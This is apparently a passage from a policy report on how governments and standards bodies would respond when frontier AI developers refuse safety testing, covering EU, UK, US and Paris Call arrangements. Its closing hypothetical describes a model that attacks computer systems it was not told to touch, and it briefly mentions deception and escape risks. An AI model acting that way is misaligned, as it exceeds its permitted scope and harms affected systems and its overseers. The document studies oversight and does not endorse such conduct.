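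If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying. It can also test the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Montgomery Ward seizure suggests that the Commission should choose its first target carefully. If the Commission fined Meta for omitting something that only the code mentions, Meta could repeat Kaplan's argument in court. A fine for ignoring a formal request would be much easier to defend, because the Act itself obliges companies to answer.

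### Models withheld from the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no such powers. The British government founded it in 2023, and it tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and they had usually been willing. Early access to American models became central to the government's claim to lead the world in AI safety.

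In September 2026 that access became uncertain. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and noted that Anthropic had already withheld another model from the institute that month. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

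The evidence is much better for that earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, than for the three launched on 22 September:

| Model | Developer | What is known about British testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | The institute tested it before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | The institute's director acknowledged that it had no access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly covered by the White House request |
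| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly covered by the White House request |

Anthropic did not comment on Politico's report. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This comes close to saying that the government was controlling the timing, but Anthropic did not say that officials had told it to exclude the institute. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and has not said publicly whether it complied.

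A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg described the policy as a change. The institute's test of Astra does not settle which account is right, because US authorities may have tested that model first and then let OpenAI share it. Earlier in the year, the administration had gone further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

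The institute could do little except keep asking. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and early access to some of the most capable models. It could test a model after its public release, when users would already be exposed to any dangerous flaw, but Anthropic had not released Mythos 5.1 to the public.

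On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters asked the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The reversal does not show that either company has since handed over the models it was holding back.

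### Why a government's request is a different kind of refusal

When a company refuses for its own reasons, a testing body can offer concessions such as better protection for trade secrets, a shorter test or a chance to answer the findings before publication. None of these would have helped the institute in September, because the British government had to persuade Washington rather than the companies, which had given no sign of objecting to the institute's tests.

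A government's request can also affect every developer in its territory at once. In the threshold model, a refusal spreads because one member reacts to another. After a government request, two competitors could hold back their models in the same month without reacting to each other. They can also reverse course just as suddenly, whereas companies that left one by one would probably have to be won back individually.

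Public pressure is weaker too. A developer that keeps a model from safety testers would normally have to explain why, but one following a White House request can point to national security. The developers may still deserve some blame. As far as the reports show, the White House made a request, not a legal order. Politico described the companies as having to choose between keeping their models from the institute and risking the administration's displeasure. That choice was difficult because the government could restrict their exports and was a potential buyer of their products.

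The October reversal makes it possible to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. If a developer resumes testing once the request is gone, the request was probably the main reason it refused. If it still withholds its models, it has other reasons, and the institute can start bargaining over those. Finding out will take a few months, and the institute will have to be somewhat open about which models it has received.

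A legal backstop would not have solved the problem either. If Britain had required developers to submit models before selling them there, the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and their choice would have depended on which could hurt them more. The European AI Office is in roughly this position, since it can demand access to a model and fine a company that obstructs it. If the White House asked developers to keep a model from Brussels, a company with a turnover of €150 billion would have to weigh angering the administration against a fine of up to €4.5 billion. British officials could not threaten companies with anything comparable for declining a voluntary test.

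### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 government leaders, researchers and company heads, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest summary of its terms.

Developers of advanced models promised to report publicly on what their systems can do and where they are dangerous, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to build ways of shutting them down and to strengthen their internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to create a common framework for evaluations, covering malicious use and loss of control, to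 put non-sensitive results in a public repository and to improve early warnings of serious incidents.

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed. So did ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero and SaferAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Seven of the ten companies had already signed the European code, so the call mostly attracted developers that were willing to make such promises anyway. The two lists compare as follows for some of the better-known companies:

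| Company | European code | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Google, IBM | Signed | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not a signatory |
| Meta | Declined | Not a signatory |
| Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Not a signatory | Signed |

BetaKit pointed out that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Google signed the European code, which gives it an advantage under a law it has to obey anyway, but the Paris call offers a company only a better reputation. Google may have stayed out for that reason, or it may have had doubts about the wording or been slow. The call remains open to new signatories, so a party that was absent in November has not necessarily refused.

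The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the talks but did not sign. In September Donald Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain and Japan also took part without signing. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wanted to pursue the subject through the G20 in 2027, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the European Union had no official representative there, although it has the strongest enforcement powers of any party discussed in this section.

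OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their own government did not, so they were evidently willing to differ from it over a declaration that had no legal force and required little of them. It is less clear what they would do if the White House again asked them to delay a foreign test. Agreeing would conflict with their promise to admit independent experts, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. No organisation oversees the call, so the other signatories could only complain.

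### Anthropic's conditional pause

A developer can also make a safety promise on its own, with no other party to the agreement, and then change it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

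Anthropic described a free-rider problem in which it expected to be put at a disadvantage. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence over safety research. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that some safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

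Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but was worried by it. The old policy had fixed thresholds that were supposed to trigger action, and he thought that without them danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

Critics can also object to the condition itself. Suppose developer *i* has reached a level of capability *x*_i, and its policy is to pause only if it leads every rival by at least *L*:

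*x*_i − max(*x*_j) ≥ *L*, for all rivals *j*.

If *L* is greater than zero, at most one developer can meet this condition at a time, and in a close race none does. A rival could therefore release the leader from its promise by keeping up. Suppose all developers adopted the policy and required a six-month lead. A developer three months ahead would carry on, and so would everyone behind it, however dangerous their models were.

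Anthropic could reply that an unconditional pause has its own defect. If the leader stops for six months and a rival three months behind does not, the rival takes the lead halfway through. The pause then delays the first dangerous model by three months, and the company that refused to pause builds it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it and how much worse the rival's safeguards are.

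Both arguments would be weaker if developers could promise to pause together and check that the others had paused. Without such an arrangement, a conditional pledge also leaves the company to judge whether its own condition has been met. It has to estimate its lead over competitors whose unreleased models it has never seen, and it would lose a lot of money if it decided the lead was large enough to require a pause.

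### Whether one refusal led to another

The order of these events is very weak evidence of whether one caused another, though in sequence they can look like a spreading refusal. Meta rejected the European code, and 13 days later xAI accepted a third of its chapters. Anthropic loosened its pledge the following February, two developers came under pressure to withhold models in September, and Google and Meta were missing from the Paris list in November.

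xAI's partial signature is the likeliest case of imitation in Europe, because it came soon after Meta's announcement and both companies objected that the rules went too far. But xAI had its own complaint about copyright, and Meta's example did not persuade it to reject the whole code. Most of the large developers had the same example in front of them and signed in full.

A few refusals would also be expected by chance. If six developers decide independently and each has a one-in-three chance of refusing (an invented figure), two or more will refuse about 65% of the time. Two refusals in a group that small would not show that the developers influenced one another without other evidence.

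The companies also share a government, whose attitude may explain several of the refusals. The US administration criticised the European code in 2025 and asked for models to be withheld from Britain in 2026. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that it had also declined to sign an earlier declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That was five months before Meta's decision, so what Meta or Google did isn't needed to explain the US absence from the Paris call. Britain, also absent from the call, had declined to sign the 2025 declaration too.

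Anthropic's policy change is the only one of these events that a company explained by what its rivals might do. It worried that competitors in general would keep going. It did not name Meta's refusal of a European code as the reason, and its other reasons might have been enough to prompt the change. This supports the idea that developers watch one another, but it is poor evidence that any particular refusal led others to refuse.

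The European list of signatories gives some evidence that one company's refusal does not lead others to leave. More than a year after Meta declined, none of the large companies that had signed in full had left, although the Commission would have let them withdraw at any time. A purely voluntary body may be less stable. The AI Act would still have applied to any company that left, and the company would have lost the code's legal advantages, so the other developers had good reason to stay whatever Meta did.

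The best evidence that refusals spread would be a developer that accepted a test or signed a code, then withdrew soon after a rival refused, with no new law or White House request that could explain the withdrawal. Internal documents might also show this, but companies rarely publish them. The record so far covers less than a year and a half and perhaps eight large developers. In the case that most resembles a joint withdrawal, the White House had asked both companies to withdraw.

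## Testing the planned AI standards bodies against a refusal

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body while the British institute waited for access to new American models. Six companies signed an accord on safety controls at the White House that month, and lawmakers in several states and in Congress were working on audit requirements. No leading developer has yet defied any of these arrangements, so their rules are the main evidence of how they would work if one did.

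### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan began with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wanted a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Washington would back the body, AI companies would pay for it, and it would test the most advanced models for cyber, biological and "deception" risks. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, and industry, government and open-source developers would also have representatives.

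Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so a developer that refused would lose little. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, and a refusal would then shut the developer out of the American market. But a leading developer that refused early could also delay this requirement, because the evaluators would find it hard to show that their tests were reliable for the strongest models without access to them.

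Hassabis's proposal would cover every frontier model (the most capable systems), whatever its country of origin, and exempt start-ups and academic systems. He did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could stop a release without waiting for a voluntary stage to succeed.

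Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, but they did not. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites a report that the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private body. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If this account is right, two companies outside the founding group helped to deny the body government backing before it existed.

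OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any members beyond themselves.

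The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs tests, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to run enough.

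The Authority would also define which models need evaluation. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but might include them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority could therefore open without one of the companies most likely to resist it. This would avoid an early confrontation, but would leave the founders bound by standards that a large competitor could ignore.

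Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a statute, the Authority could publish a finding, withhold a certificate or expel a member, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model. Expulsion might hurt the Authority more than the developer. If the three founders funded it equally, losing one would remove a third of the budget, and the other two would each have to pay 50% more to make up the difference.

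### Why brokers cannot simply leave FINRA

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and far stronger powers over them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires brokers and dealers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Section 15(b)(8) also forbids nearly all of them to trade unless they belong to a registered securities association. The main exception is for firms that trade only on exchanges they belong to. FINRA is the only registered association for ordinary brokers, so expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business.

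Brokers could originally choose whether to join FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which opened in 1939 under a 1938 law. The law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders better prices than they gave the public, so brokers who stayed out lost the discounts that dealers gave one another. From the 1960s the SEC directly supervised brokers outside the association, until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

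That history is mildly encouraging for the Standards Authority, since the dealers' association lasted more than forty years with voluntary membership. But the association had a statute and a federal supervisor from the start, and its members could lawfully make staying out expensive.

If a member firm refuses to hand over records, FINRA can give it 21 days' notice of suspension. The firm can then comply or ask for a hearing. If it does neither, FINRA's rules provide for automatic expulsion three months after the notice. A suspended firm can return by supplying the records, but an expelled firm has to reapply and show why FINRA should admit it despite its history.

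In a misconduct dispute, a hearing panel decides first. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can discipline FINRA for failing to enforce them. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but the SEC's supervision probably does more to reassure a firm that its competitors are not judging it for their own benefit.

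Even with these safeguards, courts have worried about letting a private body close a business. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought expulsion without prior government review was probably unconstitutional. If Congress gave an AI body similar power, it would probably have to require government review before any closure took effect.

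Copying FINRA would also be difficult because there are so few leading AI developers. When FINRA expels one of its 3,000 firms, customers can usually move their accounts elsewhere. Barring a leading developer from the American market could disrupt thousands of businesses, and perhaps government departments, that had built products on its models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Mondaq describes the accord's four layers of control:

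1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that management acts on them.

Meta's signature is useful because the company had refused to sign the European code the year before, but the accord requires much less than the code. It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. A developer could choose an undemanding auditor, keep the results private and still comply with the accord.

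The signatories added dates when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. CNA gives the terms from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

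Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still called the accord nonbinding after this meeting. But the deadlines make stalling easier to spot, because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. It will be harder for them to judge whether the controls are effective, because the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

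The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, formally adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February 2027, so the task force should know by then which companies met the deadlines. Its leaders had warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

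One of those leaders may be able to act on the warning. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so over broken privacy promises. It might bring a similar case against a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit, but a developer that openly admitted it had not hired an auditor would not have deceived consumers.

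TechCentral wrote that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June proved that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. A developer might therefore hesitate to ignore a serious finding even without a penalty in the accord. But officials who can decide case by case may excuse a company they favour or punish one they dislike. A developer that expects this has less reason to trust the auditors and more reason to win over the officials.

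### Audit laws that could act as a backstop

State laws already cover some developers that would not join a voluntary body. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

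Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). A developer that disliked the auditors' standards could not lawfully skip an audit. But if auditors mainly check whether a company followed its procedures, rather than testing its models, a developer could pass with a dangerous model, much as chemical companies with good paperwork could pass their certification audits. The accord's external auditors are due about a year before the first Illinois audits, so the voluntary arrangement will have to work alone at first.

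California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills in 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws could supply the auditor qualifications that the White House accord lacks. As described there, however, they regulate the assessors but do not require developers to hire them.

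Newsom's own recommendations of 18 November also suggest that California does not already have compulsory testing. He proposed that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature agrees, a developer that refused to comply would be breaking state law, and officials could stop a dangerous model without asking other developers to act against a competitor.

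In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that OpenAI supported it. Evaluators already inside would not need the company to submit a finished model, so a refusal would be visible earlier. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. The bill had not become law by late November.

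Anthropic has drafted a competing federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says it would apply to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

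Involving a judge protects developers from a capricious official, and the high threshold keeps the government from blocking ordinary products. But with a threshold that high, a developer could ignore many serious findings without risking a halt. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. If Congress passed it in that form, the Illinois audits might never begin.

Australia's government has outlined a simpler design. On 10 November it announced plans to require every frontier AI company operating there to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and "significant penalties" for those that refuse. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and no threshold for deciding which companies it covers. A developer might also prefer to leave a market of Australia's size rather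 than change a model for it, though leaving the United States would be a much harder choice.

### Cohere and the charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Standard. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported a related complaint from smaller developers, who were unhappy about government standards they could not see.

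Testing can burden a small company even if the rules treat everyone alike. Suppose it costs $5 million to prepare a model for evaluation. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 5% for one with sales of $100 million. Hassabis proposed exempting start-ups to address this. A mostly independent board would also make it harder for large companies to write tests that only they could pass. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended cooperation as a way to give developers enough time to work safely.

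The exemption addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about control. A company like Cohere would have to meet the full standard, written by the founders, as soon as its models could compete with theirs. The Authority could address more of the objection by giving smaller developers seats before they qualify for testing, publishing its draft standards and letting an outside panel set the threshold. These changes would also help it survive a refusal, because a large developer that walked out could no longer claim to speak for everyone the founders had excluded.

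### How competition law limits the Authority

American competition law forbids rivals to agree on measures that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections with two outside dealers, without giving the dealers an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable, even though Congress had given it the job of policing its members.

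Standard-setters face the same danger. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing a plastic alternative in its building code. They won the vote, and the plastic maker sued. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that governments' frequent adoption of the code did not by itself shield Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, from liability.

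The Authority could reduce the risk by testing models, reporting what it finds and leaving each customer to decide what to buy. A 2004 law gives standards organisations some protection from large damages if they use open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal, but it does not protect the companies that take part. An agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to deny computing power to a developer that failed a test would be much riskier. So would an agreement to slow their own releases, because it could look like an ordinary restriction of output.

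The sanctions most likely to make a large developer comply are also the most likely to get the Authority sued, and the safest ones may be too weak. Close federal supervision can sometimes protect a self-regulatory organisation from competition claims. In 1975, the Supreme Court rejected such a claim over the stock exchange's commission rates because the SEC had power over them. The founders lost the prospect of that protection, at least for now, when the executive order stalled.

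### Seats for workers

None of these arrangements is known to reserve a seat for workers. Hassabis's plan gives seats to experts, industry, government and open-source developers, while the White House accord relies on committees of company directors. By contrast, unions held half the seats on the Bangladesh Accord's steering committee.

The usual justification is that judging a model's capabilities requires technical knowledge, which a union official may not have. But the developers' employees have it, and they may know things that a visiting evaluator misses, as the engineers on the shifts at Peach Bottom did. In September 2026, two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly warned about the risks of AI in general, but they did not report a particular failed test.

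Many employees own shares that could lose value if a release is late, which gives them a financial interest in avoiding delays. Workers elsewhere, whose jobs or safety might depend on a model, have different interests, and one seat could not represent both groups. A confidential way for staff to reach the Authority might therefore be more useful than a single labour seat. The advantage of a seat is that its holder could resign publicly if the board ignored a serious finding, alerting people who would never see the private audit report.

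### A large developer ignores a finding

The arrangements answer the main questions about a refusal as follows:

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who holds seats or decides | What a refusal brings | How to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Not settled; Meta not expected at first | Not settled | No announced penalty | No announced procedure |
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers and dealers | Public and industry board members; the SEC and courts review penalties | Suspension, then expulsion | Comply while suspended, or reapply after expulsion |
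| White House accord | Six signatories | Each company's own board committee | No penalty | Resume the controls at any time |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers under the law, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | A breach of state law | Complete the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Leading developers | Outside evaluators inside the company | A breach of federal law, if passed | Admit the evaluators |
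| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | The Commerce Department and a federal judge | A court can halt a model in extreme cases | Satisfy the court |

Suppose the Authority opens early in 2027 and a large American developer joins. On 1 March the company submits a model it plans to release on the 31st. The evaluators find that the model sometimes attacks computer systems it was not told to touch, and on 20 March they advise two months of further work. The company replies that the attacks happened only in an artificial test and decides to release the model on time.

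Under the accord, the company's auditor can take the problem to the board committee. If the directors side with management, nobody outside the company has the right to overrule them. The task force can apply pressure, but the Illinois audits are months away. California can seek a penalty if the company has broken its own published framework, but the framework may permit the release if it leaves the final decision to the chief executive.

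The company then weighs the cost of complying against the expected loss from a sanction, as employers did under the wartime boards. Say the company would lose $300 million for each month of delay, or $600 million in all. The other figures below are equally invented, apart from California's maximum penalty for one violation:

| Sanction | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
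| One California penalty | Certain | $1 million | $1 million |
| Customers leave after a published finding | 1 in 4 | $1.6 billion | $400 million |
| Customers leave because their contracts require a certificate | 1 in 2 | $1.6 billion | $800 million |
| Six months' exclusion from the American market | 1 in 8 | $6 billion | $750 million |

The company releases the model if it fears only the California penalty or the published finding. It waits if enough customers require the Authority's certificate in their contracts, or if it sees even a one-in-eight chance of losing the American market for six months. Without a licensing law, the Authority's best hope is therefore to persuade banks, hospitals and government departments, before the first refusal, to require its certificate. Each customer should decide separately, so that the requirement does not become an organised boycott.

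If the company that ignored the evaluators gains customers and keeps its certificate, a competitor that delayed its own model after a similar finding has little reason to wait next time. The Authority should withhold the certificate from that version of the company's model and publish the reason, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should keep the company as a member, because expelling it would end the Authority's access to the company's next model.

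The company also needs a way to return to the certification process without a private deal. It could ask a second panel, with no members from rival developers, to repeat the disputed test within two weeks. If the panel finds the same attacks, the company can earn a certificate by correcting the model and resubmitting it. If the panel does not find them, the Authority should publicly withdraw the finding and offer the competitor that delayed its own release the same right to a retest.
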